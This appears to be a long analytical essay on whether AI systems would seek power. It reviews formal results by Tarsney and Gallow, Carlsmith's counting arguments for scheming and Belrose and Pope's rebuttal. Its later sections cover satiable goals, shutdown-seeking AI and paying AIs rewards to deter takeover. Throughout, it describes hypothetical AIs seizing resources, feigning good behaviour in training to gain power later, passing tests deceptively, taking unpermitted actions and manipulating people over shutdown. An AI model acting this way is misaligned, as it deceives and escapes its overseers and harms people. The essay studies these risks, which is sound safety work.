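Suppose a planet will end up covered in telescopes, factories or wilderness. Tarsney calls a set of probabilities for these outcomes a "lottery". An agent has more power, in his sense, if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. His first three results depend on what it means for one set to be larger than another.

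**One set contains the other.** One option lets an AI choose telescopes or factories, and another lets it choose telescopes, factories or wilderness. Wilderness is its favourite a third of the time, and then it picks the larger set. Otherwise both options offer its favourite and it picks between them at random, so it picks the larger set 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3 of the time. Tarsney proves that a random agent is always more likely than not to choose the larger set in cases like this.

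**One set lies strictly inside the other.** For example, one option gives each of three results a probability of 1/3, and another lets the AI choose any result with certainty. Unless the AI is completely indifferent between the results, it can do better than the even lottery by shifting some probability to a result it prefers. Tarsney proves that in such cases an agent with randomly drawn desires chooses the larger set with probability 1.

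**One set contains a relabelled copy of the other.** The sets may offer different lotteries, but swapping the names of some outcomes would make the larger set contain the smaller. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger set, but not necessarily more likely. Tarsney shows this with a three-outcome example.

| | Telescopes | Factories | Wilderness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
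| Option 2, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Option 2, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the names "telescopes" and "factories", Option 1 becomes the first lottery of Option 2, so Option 2 offers more power. But the extra lottery only makes factories more likely and telescopes less likely. An AI that prefers telescopes chooses Option 1, and an AI that prefers factories chooses Option 2. Each preference is equally likely, so the AI is equally likely to choose either option, despite Option 2's additional power. Tarsney also proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the larger set if the relabelled copy of the smaller set lies strictly inside it.

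Gallow had already objected to definitions that make power useful by default. If power means being able to achieve your ends without giving anything up, he wrote, then it is useful only in the way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his own results also apply to risk. Suppose one position is more powerful than another, in that the set of lotteries available from the weaker position lies strictly inside the set available from the stronger one. Nearly every agent would then accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get the stronger position.

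Tarsney's results also cover survival, information and resources. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, and it could usually have had the same one by surviving and doing nothing. An agent with free information can ignore it, so the information never reduces its options. Money, energy and computing power would increase an agent's options in every direction if they helped with every goal, but he calls that assumption a considerable idealisation.

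Real choices rarely meet these conditions, because most acts rule something out. For example, once an AI has seized a planet, it can never again have that planet untouched. If the AI cares whether the planet is untouched, taking it doesn't give the AI everything that leaving it would have.

### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options, by power or by anything else, can correctly predict for every pair which option a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses two kinds of influence. To apply them to the planet, suppose an AI can either negotiate with people or seize part of the planet. If it negotiates, it can veto one of the three results and leave the other two equally likely. If it seizes part of the planet, it can raise the probability of its favourite result to 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the others.

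An AI that values two results at 1 and the third at 0 will negotiate, because it expects 1 from negotiating and 4/5 from seizing. An AI that values one result at 1 and the other two at 0 will seize, because it expects 3/5 from seizing and 1/2 from negotiating. Agents that are easy to please therefore negotiate to avoid the worst result, while those that are hard to please seize to get a better chance of the best one.

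If the AI values the best result at 1 and the worst at 0, it negotiates whenever it values the middle one at more than 1/3. If we draw the three values independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then rescale them this way, the AI negotiates two times out of three. But Tarsney's conditions also allow distributions in which nearly every agent negotiates, and others in which nearly every agent seizes. So even if we treat all outcomes alike, the probability that an AI negotiates depends on whether AIs usually value the middle result close to the best or close to the worst.

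### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks these comparisons matter less if an AI has a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position offers an agent higher expected utility. Absolute power is an idealisation, but he argues that the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty would be almost as attractive. The theory should then predict an AI's choices better when the AI has that opportunity than when it is among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and can mean giving up something like a quiet private life.

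This argument is convincing about how attractive near-absolute power would be, but it needs an exception when Tarsney extends it to the probability that an agent chooses such power. A tiny imperfection in that power can change an agent's choice when the agent can already get its favourite result without taking anything. Suppose that leaving a planet alone guarantees wilderness, and taking it lets an AI choose any of the three results with certainty. AIs that prefer wilderness are indifferent between the options, so half of them take the planet, which brings the share of all AIs that take it to 83%. If taking it delivers the chosen result only 99% of the time, all the AIs that prefer wilderness leave it alone, and the share falls to slightly below 67%.

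Tarsney leaves it to future research to work out how often a random agent would seek power if it might fail. We can calculate this for a simple case with three possible results, each with a probability of 1/3 if the AI leaves the planet alone. If it tries to take the planet, success brings its favourite result and failure brings the worst one. The values the AI places on the three results are again independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Every AI tries if the chance of failure is below 1/3, half of them try if it is 1/2, and none try if it is above 2/3. If leaving the planet alone instead gave an AI a 90% chance of its favourite result and a 10% chance of the worst one, it would try only if the chance of failure was below 10%.

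An agent can also gain power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings anyone else suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks power must be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way, but he doesn't prove when an agent that seeks power would also disempower others.

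### Taking the resources or leaving them

For the same choice, Gallow's approach can give a probability of 50% and Tarsney's a probability of 100%. Suppose again that if an AI leaves the planet alone, each of the three results has a probability of 1/3. Suppose also that an attempt to take the planet always succeeds. The table gives the probability that the AI takes the planet when we draw the values of all the possible worlds independently from the same normal distribution.

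| | The AI cares only about the result | The same result is a different world if the AI took the planet |
|---|---|---|
| **Taking the planet gives the AI no further say** | 50% | 50% |
| **Taking the planet lets the AI choose the result** | 100% | 81% |

The top row is Gallow's result for a single choice between two acts. The 100% is Tarsney's result for a set of lotteries that lies strictly inside another. To get the 81%, we use Gallow's grand worlds but let the AI choose what to do with the planet after taking it. The AI then compares the average of the three worlds in which it left the planet alone with the best of the three in which it took it, and the average is higher only 19% of the time.

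Most of the disagreement comes from whether the AI can choose anything after taking the resources. An AI that took resources could normally decide how to use them, so the bottom row is more realistic. Gallow's own result about later choices also supports that row. His even odds between any two acts or complete plans are correct, but they don't imply that taking and leaving are equally likely first steps.

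The rest of the disagreement depends on whether an AI can have preferences about the act of taking itself. Tarsney's model can allow for this if we include the act in the description of each outcome. Taking the planet then no longer offers everything that leaving it does, so his first two results don't apply. His result about relabelled copies still applies, but it guarantees only that the AI is at least as likely to take the planet as to leave it.

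The 81% figure goes too far in the other direction, because it depends on assuming that a factory on a seized planet has nothing in common with a factory on a planet the AI left alone. More plausibly, an AI would value factories about equally in both cases and also care somewhat about having seized the planet. So suppose each result has the same basic value whether or not the AI takes the planet, and taking it is equally likely to add or subtract a random amount. How likely the AI is to take the planet then depends on how large that amount tends to be.

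| Standard deviation of the value of taking, compared with that of the results | Probability that the AI takes the planet |
|---|---|
| Zero | 100% |
| Half as large | 90% |
| Equal | 78% |
| Three times as large | 61% |
| Ten times as large | 53% |

Tarsney considers a similar possibility in his conclusion. An agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse it even when power would serve its other goals, so we couldn't be certain which option an agent would choose. But he argues that if we know nothing about an agent's desires, we should think it no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. He suggests that such an agent could still be more likely than not to choose power. The table fits this suggestion, since the probability approaches 50% but never falls below it.

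Gallow is right that random desires don't by themselves make catastrophe the default outcome, but his even odds would still be alarming if taking the resources meant disaster for people. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

To get a probability well below 50% in this example, we would need a reason to expect an aversion to taking, a high chance of failure, or goals that are already well served by leaving the planet alone. If the value of taking varied as much as the value of the results, but its average was two standard deviations below zero, the AI would take the planet only about 15% of the time. Whether an AI has such an aversion depends on how it came to have its desires, and both models are built on the assumption that we know nothing about that.

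## Counting the goals that training could produce

An AI's goals result from its training. Developers use a procedure called gradient descent, in which they give a neural network tasks, score the results, and adjust the network's internal numbers in many small steps, each in a direction that would have raised the score. A network whose only goal was to count sheep would score badly, and the next steps would change it. So we can discard most possible goals and count only those that would have led to good scores throughout training, as Krakovna and Kramar did for simple agents.

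The best-known count of this kind is about scheming, which means behaving well during training in order to gain power later for other ends. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks how likely training is to produce a schemer. He considers only AIs that pursue goals coherently and understand their own situation, including how developers train them.

### Four kinds of AI that score well

Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins, and it becomes very good at it. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of AI that would behave this way:

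- One wants gold coins, as the developers intended.
- One wants something that always came with the coins in training, such as round gold things.
- One wants the reward itself.
- One is a schemer. It wants something else, such as paperclips, and collects coins because a good record in training will help it gain power later.

Carlsmith calls the period over which training rewards results an "episode". To score well in training, an AI that isn't a schemer needs a goal closely tied to what earns reward within the episode. A schemer can score well with a very wide range of goals that extend beyond the episode, such as wanting paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. Counted by their possible goals, most high-scoring AIs are therefore schemers. According to the counting argument, we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

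The counting argument for scheming is better than a count of all possible goals because it allows for the developers' efforts. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but that doesn't make cars nearly impossible to build. The scheming argument's premises are that training will find an AI that scores well and that scoring well isn't enough to rule out schemers.

Even if we could count schemers perfectly, we wouldn't know how many AIs would take all resources or harm people. An AI that schemes to bring about happiness counts as a schemer, and people might do well or badly under its rule. AIs that aren't schemers can also be dangerous. Carlsmith warns that an AI that wants only reward within the episode might try to take over to get it.

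### The strict argument and the hazy one

Carlsmith doubts what he calls the strict counting argument, that training will probably produce a schemer because more schemers than other AIs score well. The most natural way to justify this is to assume that training is equally likely to produce any high-scoring AI, but schemers as a group differ from other AIs in ways that could affect training. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its plans and keep checking for a chance to act on them, while other AIs could put that effort into the task.

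He illustrates the problem with made-up numbers. Suppose that, among the goals that score well, 2^100 are schemers' goals for every one that isn't. If one step of gradient descent can halve the number of goals that remain possible, then 100 extra steps could be enough to overcome those odds. A very large training run might have more than a million steps.

The steps help only if they remove a larger share of the schemers' goals than of the others. If a step removes half of each group, the odds stay at 2^100 to one. But a very small difference could be enough. If each step reduced the odds in favour of schemers by just 1%, about 6,900 steps would make them even. Starting from 2^200 to one, it would take about 13,800. So whether scheming lowers an AI's reward at all matters much more than whether the count is 2^100 or 2^200.

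Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument, though he describes it as "unprincipled and informal". There seem to be lots of ways for an AI to end up as a schemer and still score well, so without a good reason to think that training will avoid them, we should take the possibility seriously. The number of goals still matters somewhat in this argument. For example, an AI might also behave well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but he wouldn't give that possibility much weight, because it requires one peculiar goal.

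He mentions a related argument from Mark Xu, who counts the things an AI pursues. A powerful AI will pursue many things, most of them only as a means to something else. So if we see an AI pursuing high scores, it probably wants them for some further purpose, just as most people who want money want it for what it buys. But the comparison with money works less well for high scores, because training has rewarded them directly, millions of times.

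Carlsmith doesn't give a separate probability for either counting argument. His overall estimate is a probability of about 25% that an AI would perform well in substantial part to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. The estimate is for an AI somewhat better than humans that developers have trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. He says the number comes from his gut, and that a fairly large part of the case for it rests on some version of the counting argument. He also worries that he takes the possibility seriously partly because the people around him do.

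### Whether scheming would pay

Both counting arguments assume that scheming would be a good strategy for most long-term goals. On the usual account, a scheming AI behaves well during training so that training won't change its goals. But training keeps adjusting the AI's internal numbers even then, so its goals might change anyway. Carlsmith imagines stacking bricks in the desert for a million years to earn a fortune for charity, while a machine keeps modifying his brain to make him better at stacking. By the end, he might care about bricks instead of charity.

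For scheming to succeed, an AI with the same goal also has to gain power eventually. An AI too weak to escape would have to influence the goals of its successor, and perhaps of later ones, while people were watching. Suppose an AI estimates a 60% chance that its goal survives training and, if it does, a 20% chance that an AI with that goal gains power. Scheming then has a 12% chance of success, so it makes sense only if the AI values success at more than about eight times what it gives up by behaving well.

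Some AIs might give up almost nothing by behaving well, and others might want something so vast that even a small chance of getting it would be worth a large sacrifice. For the rest, scheming may be a bad plan, and we should remove their goals from the count. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that AIs with different goals could agree to share power, which would make it less important for each to protect its own goal. But he notes that some other reasons scheming might still work require an AI to value something specific, such as surviving even if its goals change. The argument from the number of goals gets weaker as the required goal gets more specific.

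### The comparison with overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (February 2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attack the principle of indifference and also argue that counting leads to a false prediction about ordinary neural networks. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. There are far more ways to get only the training examples right than to get nearly everything right, so if counting were a good guide, trained networks would almost always overfit. In fact they usually generalise, which means they do well on new examples too.

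One of their examples is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible complete tables of answers, right or wrong. That number has more than 430 million digits. The researchers trained the network on 992 problems. The number of tables that get all 992 right still has more than 430 million digits. By a rough estimate, only about one in 10^185,000,000 of those tables gets more than half of the other sums right, yet the network learned to solve new problems.

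Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse, when researchers scale the starting values and the size of the training steps appropriately. Someone counting functions would expect larger networks to overfit more, because they can represent more functions and most of the extra functions would do badly on new examples.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to answer a possible objection from defenders of the counting argument, that networks generalise only because they can't represent the bad solutions. The researchers deliberately trained networks to fail on new examples by rewarding them for getting their training examples right and for doing badly on a separate set. The resulting networks had near-perfect accuracy in training but less than 53% on new examples, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training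 reached 98.5% on new examples, even though many of the bad networks had internal numbers close to those of the ordinarily trained one.

The experiment seriously weakens any argument that relies only on the number of bad networks. Bad networks were plentiful and nearby, yet ordinary training avoided them without being designed to. But the good network couldn't be told apart from the bad ones by its accuracy in training, and an extra reward was enough to produce the bad ones. So the experiment does much less to weaken the argument that a particular feature of training would reward scheming.

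Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising by itself in future AIs is perhaps 0.1% or less. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner also writes that the counting argument for scheming provides about zero evidence. Even if he is right, an argument that provides no evidence does not change the probability of scheming. Lowering it from 25% to 0.1% would require strong evidence against scheming, not just a refutation of one argument for it.

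Belrose and Pope give two reasons to doubt that training would produce a schemer. They say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have difficulty carrying out the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Both points are more useful than a count because they concern how networks learn. However, the first applies less to an AI that writes out its reasoning, since it can spread a long chain over many steps. As for the second, a model that answers two almost identical questions differently because one word has changed is already doing something like what Belrose and Pope consider hard.

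### What overfitting tells us about scheming

Carlsmith replied that it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had tested it. He extended his example of Bob, who probably chose one of the many Chinese restaurants in his city. Suppose the city also has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting them would lead us to expect that Bob spent his afternoon at a film. If we learn that he played golf instead, we can conclude that he likes golf, but we haven't learned that he avoids Chinese food.

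To apply the overfitting comparison to scheming, we need to know why training produces networks that generalise, and whether schemers lack the property responsible. Carlsmith points out that a schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards, so in one sense it generalises perfectly. If the property is simplicity, we have to ask whether schemers are simpler than other AIs. The hazy argument is therefore still a reason to keep an open mind, though a weaker one. Belrose and Pope showed that "lots of ways" can be a very poor guide to what training produces, so anyone who relies on it needs to explain why scheming is different.

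Another objection is that the people who trained early networks presumably learned to prevent overfitting by trial and error, so their success doesn't show that the original worry was foolish. Nobody has had the same practice at preventing scheming. This is a fair warning against judging a new problem by a solved one, but the strict argument still fails. If a few decades of work can overcome odds of one in 10^185,000,000, we can infer very little from the size of the odds about how hard the work is.

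The objection is more convincing about how researchers detect failures. They detect overfitting by testing a network on examples kept out of its training. An overfitted network doesn't try to hide the problem, but a schemer that recognises a test will try to pass it. So developers could repeat the methods that worked against overfitting, see excellent results, and still not know whether the AI had the goal they wanted.

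A discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay brings up a case where the failure was easy to see. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead. Putting the coin in random places in just a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. An astronomical number of strange rules would also have fitted the new training data, but the AI learned the intended one. This supports Belrose and Pope, because a little more data had a far larger effect than counting the possible rules would suggest. But the researchers had to know what to vary, and the AI was not aware that it was in training.

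### Counting the settings of a network

Some defenders reply that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things when they counted every possible table of answers. Most of those tables would each take about 179 megabytes to write down. Training sets the network's internal numbers, and many different settings can give the same answers. These defenders would count the settings, or the programs a network could be running.

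A simplified example shows why this changes the result. Suppose a network has room for a million bits. It could memorise the 992 training problems in about 41,000 bits, using about 27 bits for each pair of numbers and 14 for each sum. Or it could store a general rule for addition in, say, 2,000 bits. The remaining bits can take any value without affecting the answers, so 2^959,000 settings contain the list and 2^998,000 contain the rule. The rule has 2^39,000 times as many settings, so this count implies that the network will learn to add.

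The same idea may apply to real networks, even though they don't store neat programs followed by blank space. A simple solution can leave more of a network's numbers free to vary, and so take up a larger volume in the space of possible settings. Developers also begin training by drawing those numbers at random from a distribution they chose, which gives counting settings some of the physical basis that counting a die's faces has, unlike counting goals on a list. But gradient descent then changes the numbers nonrandomly, and researchers disagree about how closely the result resembles a random choice among the settings that score well.

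This version of the argument gives the right answer about overfitting, so the comparison with overfitting doesn't refute it. This version also makes the counting argument almost the same as an argument from simplicity. One defender, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, called them "two sides of the same coin". The text "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", so if an AI takes its goal from whatever random bits come next, far more settings give it some goal or other than give it helpfulness in particular.

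As a simple case, suppose all the AIs have the same knowledge and planning ability. An AI with the intended goal needs g bits to specify that goal. A schemer can have anything in those bits, but it needs c extra bits for the reasoning that leads it to behave well in training and wait for an opportunity. So 2^(g − c) times as many settings of the bits produce schemers as produce AIs with the intended goal.

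| Bits to specify the intended goal (g) | Extra bits for scheming (c) | Settings for schemers compared with settings for the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | About a billion to one |
| 13 | 0 | About 8,000 to one |
| 13 | 13 | Equal |
| 13 | 40 | About one to 134 million |

The table assumes that nearly any string of bits would give the AI a goal that scheming would help it achieve. If only one string in a thousand would do so, each figure for schemers would fall by a factor of a thousand. The table also leaves out AIs that want reward or some close substitute for the intended goal. Including them would increase the number of settings without schemers.

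Carlsmith gives a reason to think g would be small. Any capable AI will need detailed concepts of honesty, reward and what its developers want, whether or not it cares about them. Training only has to point to one of these existing concepts to make it the AI's goal. For illustration, he supposes that a model has at least 10,000 concepts of this complexity. Picking one out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, however complicated the concept is.

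Defenders similarly argue that c would be small. They expect a powerful AI to already be able to plan far ahead and deceive people, because those abilities are useful for other things, so scheming might need hardly any extra machinery. But a count of bits doesn't measure how long a program takes to run, and a schemer has to do extra reasoning again and again. Carlsmith's best guess is that this disadvantage outweighs any advantage schemers get from simpler goals, although he thinks both effects could be too small to matter.

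So the version that best survives Belrose and Pope's criticism no longer gives a clear answer. It favours schemers by a huge margin if g is just 30 bits larger than c, and almost rules them out if c is larger by the same amount. Nobody can measure either number in a real network. Even defenders willing to count actual network settings share Turner's doubt that anyone understands networks well enough to do it.

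A critic of this approach asked what counting contributes once we weight the possibilities. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong. We can still be confident that its chance of landing heads is close to 60%, because the evidence makes some guesses much more probable than others. A defender answered that multiplying each possibility by its probability is still a kind of counting. Even if it is, the weights determine the conclusion, and people who disagree about how networks learn will choose different ones.

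### Whether an AI has a goal to count

Belrose and Pope also question whether there would be separate goals to count. Proponents of the scheming argument often treat an AI as a general planning engine with a slot for a goal, so that the goal could be changed without changing anything else. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce this design because it is inefficient. The engine would have to keep information that might be useful for any possible goal, and couldn't take shortcuts that suit the task it performs.

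They add that even an AI with a goal written inside it might not pursue that goal in any general way. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes operation plans and a second program picks the one that seems least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system considered an enormous number of plans, it might choose one in which staff constantly clean the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to choose a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because the second program learned from ordinary medical plans, and nothing in that training would lead it to give such a strange plan an extreme score.

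This is a good reason not to assume that every internal score is a goal. But the hospital system doesn't understand its own situation, and Carlsmith's argument is about AIs that do. He replies that people buy flights to New York because they want to go there, and that an AI could represent a goal and plan for it in the same way. He accepts that scheming would be a much stranger idea if AIs had goals only in some looser sense. An AI doesn't need a removable goal to scheme, but without one, a list of goals is a poor guide to the settings that training can reach.

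*counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, makes a similar point with a map. The Mercator projection makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa, although it is far smaller. Describing a whole network by its goal can distort sizes in the same way, so a group of AIs that looks large on a list of goals could take up very little of the space of network settings. A group could also look smaller on the list than it is in that space, so the comparison alone is no reason for optimism.

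### Arguments about the path of training

Carlsmith also replied to Belrose and Pope that some arguments for scheming don't treat training as a choice from a set of finished AIs. His report describes two arguments that follow the steps of training instead.

In one, an AI acquires a long-term goal early on because that goal happens to go with good performance. For example, an AI that manages a company's accounts might come to want the company to grow. Later it learns how training works and realises that developers might change its goal, so it starts to behave well to prevent that. Developers might avoid this by penalising long-term goals before the AI understands its situation, but they would have to know when it reaches that point.

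In the other, the AI understands training before its goal earns the highest possible reward. Gradient descent then makes small changes that improve its score. Reaching the intended goal might take many such changes, while a long-term goal that would make the AI seek high scores as a means to power may be closer. Carlsmith finds this worrying but points out that each small change would have to raise the score. An AI halfway to becoming a schemer might do no better than before, so training would not move it any further.

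Neither argument needs all goals to be equally probable, so the overfitting comparison doesn't refute them directly. But both still rely partly on counting. Carlsmith writes that the wide variety of goals that lead to scheming is an important part of both arguments, because it makes such a goal easier to stumble on or more likely to be nearby. If we stop trusting the count altogether, we still have a description of how a schemer could arise, but much less reason to think that one would.

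Deception can also arise for reasons unrelated to the number of possible goals. If people give careless feedback, they will sometimes reward work that only looks good, and training will then teach the AI to produce such work. Carlsmith expects this to happen by default. An AI that misleads people because training rewarded it isn't necessarily a schemer, since it may have no plans beyond the next reward. Evidence that AIs deceive people therefore isn't automatically evidence of a hidden long-term goal.

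### What tests of trained systems can tell us

Testing trained AIs avoids the problem of choosing a measure, because real training has already produced whatever goals they have. Suppose testers ran an AI 100 times with its safeguards off, and in eight runs it did something it had no permission to do.

If we treat the runs as independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anything from about 4% to 15%. Counting every forbidden action separately wouldn't make the estimate more precise, because an AI that has gone beyond its instructions once may be more likely to do so again in the same run. Even so, we would learn more about the AI from a result like this than from any count of possible goals. Equal weighting could have produced almost any figure before the test, and the test would rule out most of them for that AI in those situations.

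The 8% would describe the behavior of one finished AI, not how often training produces a schemer. Each run shows what that AI did in one situation, and running it again doesn't give it a new goal. The AI could have an ordinary goal and sometimes take shortcuts, or it could have a hidden goal and see a good opportunity in 8% of cases. More runs would make the 8% more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. To learn how often training produces each kind of AI, a laboratory would have to train many AIs separately, which is extremely expensive for the largest ones, and then determine each one's goal.

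The purpose of an action matters too. An AI might use a computer without permission because that is the quickest way to finish its task. That would be the instrumental reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but the AI might stop once the task was done. Taking a little extra access for one task is also far from taking every resource within reach. To test the larger claim, researchers would need to give the AI chances to take much more than the task required and record whether it took them.

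Switching off the safeguards makes it easier to see what an AI is inclined to do, but the rate of rule-breaking in these tests isn't the rate we should expect in ordinary use. The rate also depends on which situations testers choose. If they include more tasks that are hard to finish within the rules, they will probably see more rule-breaking from the same AI.

A far more capable AI would differ from today's systems in what it could achieve as well as in its training. The AI that wants digits of pi leaves other computers alone when its chance of success is 5% but, with the same goal, tries to seize them when its chance is 30%. If testers observed it only at 5%, they would see no attempts however many runs they did, and they could not tell from those runs what it would do with better odds. It might also behave well because it realised it was being tested.

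The rate of unsanctioned actions could instead fall as an AI becomes more capable. Some of these actions may come from misunderstanding an instruction or failing to find a permitted way to do the job, and a more capable AI would make fewer such mistakes. So if two AIs both broke the rules in 8% of runs, one could break them more often and the other less often as they became more capable, depending on why they broke them.

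## AI systems whose goals need few resources

Whether an AI takes far more resources than its task requires depends partly on whether its goal is satiable, meaning that at some point the goal gives it no reason to take more. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a scuba diver, who will fight to reach the surface if the equipment fails but doesn't stockpile oxygen at home. Their example of an insatiable preference is wanting to make the world better, which they hope people would keep doing as long as it looked easy and took few resources.

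An upper limit on utility doesn't by itself make a goal satiable. Suppose an AI with R units of resources gets a utility of R/(R + 1). Its utility is 0.9 with 9 units, 0.99 with 99 and 0.999 with 999, but it never reaches 1, so the AI always prefers more resources if acquiring them has no downside. If acquiring each unit also lowers its utility by 0.000001, it stops at 999. Each extra unit adds less utility than the last, but the AI stops only when the drawbacks of acquiring another outweigh that gain.

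### What would make an AI stop

Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or develop advanced technology, because doing so would delay the milk. But once the milk has arrived, the AI could start gathering computers to check that it really was milk, since this would no longer delay the delivery. A fixed deadline, such as "within the next ten minutes", is safer because nothing the AI does after ten minutes can change whether it succeeded.

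Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that an AI has reason to alter the universe drastically only if it cares enough about the distant future. Similarly, someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't use their minutes to raise money for better chess-playing. She doubts that training on fairly short tasks would naturally produce an AI that cares enough about the distant future, though she thinks it might. Carlsmith's accounting AI, which comes to want its company to grow, illustrates how a goal with no deadline could arise from ordinary work.

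Giving less weight to later results affects an AI's goals in much the same way as a deadline. If an AI's concern halves every three years, something 300 years away has about 10^-30 of the weight it would have today. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, so this AI would have almost no use for most of the stars. It could still have a use for Earth, which it might be able to exploit within a few years.

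An AI might care only about the score that a grading program gives its work, and have no use for more resources once that score is as high as it can be. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers find out which things an AI wants that take few resources to provide, and supply them for as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. The post describes an AI that wouldn't exchange a guaranteed reward of 1 for any gamble with more than a 1% chance of getting 0. If developers give this AI the full reward after every task, it has a reason to seize control only if it is more confident of succeeding than of receiving the reward from its developers. It should turn down a takeover with a 90% chance of success if it is 95% sure that they will give it the reward, but accept if it is only 60% sure.

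How many resources an AI needs depends heavily on its exact goal. An AI whose goal is a perfect score on its present task needs few, but one whose goal is the highest possible total over all future time will want to keep running and protecting the grader. It may also be hard to find out which goal an AI has. In the post's trial of the method on Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, the model generally denied having preferences of its own.

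*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Developers would get work out of such an AI by putting obstacles between it and shutdown. For example, they could lock its off button in a safe and give it access in return for finished tasks. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off. This goal has an unusually definite end, because an AI that has shut down can't acquire anything else.

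The AI could still do harm before it succeeded. Soares and others objected in 2015 that an AI with this goal would manipulate people into shutting it down. Related theorems in *The Shutdown Problem* show that, under some innocuous-looking conditions, agents will often try to cause or prevent a shutdown button being pressed even when they must give up something they value to do so, and that more patient agents will give up more. Goldstein and Robinson reply that their AI at least fails safely, because if it made disturbing pictures to get switched off, people would switch it off and design its next environment better. That reply works for disturbing pictures, but a very powerful AI might be able to alarm people with something much worse.

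An agent that "satisfices" accepts the first plan that meets some standard, such as a 95% chance of making a thousand paperclips, even though another plan might offer 96%. This is different from having a satiable goal, because an agent that maximised the chance of making a thousand paperclips would keep looking for a better plan.

### One insatiable goal among many

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real AI to have many complicated goals. They argue that even if it could meet nearly all of them with the output of one nuclear power plant, a single goal that it could never fully satisfy would make it want the rest of the universe's resources. They add that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is to have at least one goal that it can never fully satisfy.

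The chance that all of an AI's goals are satiable depends on how the goals are related. If an AI has 20 goals, and each independently has a 90% chance of being satiable, the chance that all 20 are satiable is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the goals are either all satiable or all insatiable, the chance is 90%.

| Number of goals | Chance that each is satiable | All satiable, if independent | All satiable, if they stand or fall together |
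|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 90% |
| 20 | 90% | 12% | 90% |
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 99% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.003% | 90% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 99% |

The true figure could also be lower than the one in either column. If every AI had exactly two insatiable goals among its 20, each goal would still have a 90% chance of being satiable, but no AI would have only satiable goals.

An AI's goals are unlikely to be completely independent, because they would all come from the same training. If every training task ended within an hour, for example, the AI might come to care only about the next hour, whatever it was doing. Training could also make all the goals insatiable together. If the goals were either all satiable or all insatiable in half of all AIs, and independent in the other half, the chance that all 20 were satiable would be about 51%. Nobody has measured anything like this in a real system,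 so the 12% is an illustration of how quickly small chances add up rather than an estimate.

The argument also assumes that the AI adds its goals together:

U = u₁ + u₂ + … + u₂₀

If the first 19 goals have reached their limits, they add a constant to U, and only the twentieth can affect what the AI does with any remaining resources. But an AI could instead judge an outcome by its lowest-scoring goal, so that U is the smallest of the 20 numbers. If the satiable goals can't score above 1, U can't either, however many paperclips the AI makes for the twentieth.

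Goals can also multiply one another. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, suggests mixing a second goal into an AI's utility function in case the first goal turns out badly. When U₁ is positive, and leaving out a very small extra term, his formula is:

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂)

U₁ could be the number of paperclips. U₂ measures the second goal on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ sets its importance. Suppose γ is 0.1, and U₂ is 1 if people are flourishing and 0 if they aren't. The AI would then give up as much as an eleventh of its paperclips, about 9%, to keep people flourishing, no matter how many paperclips it could make. With a fixed bonus instead, the most it would give up is a fixed number of paperclips.

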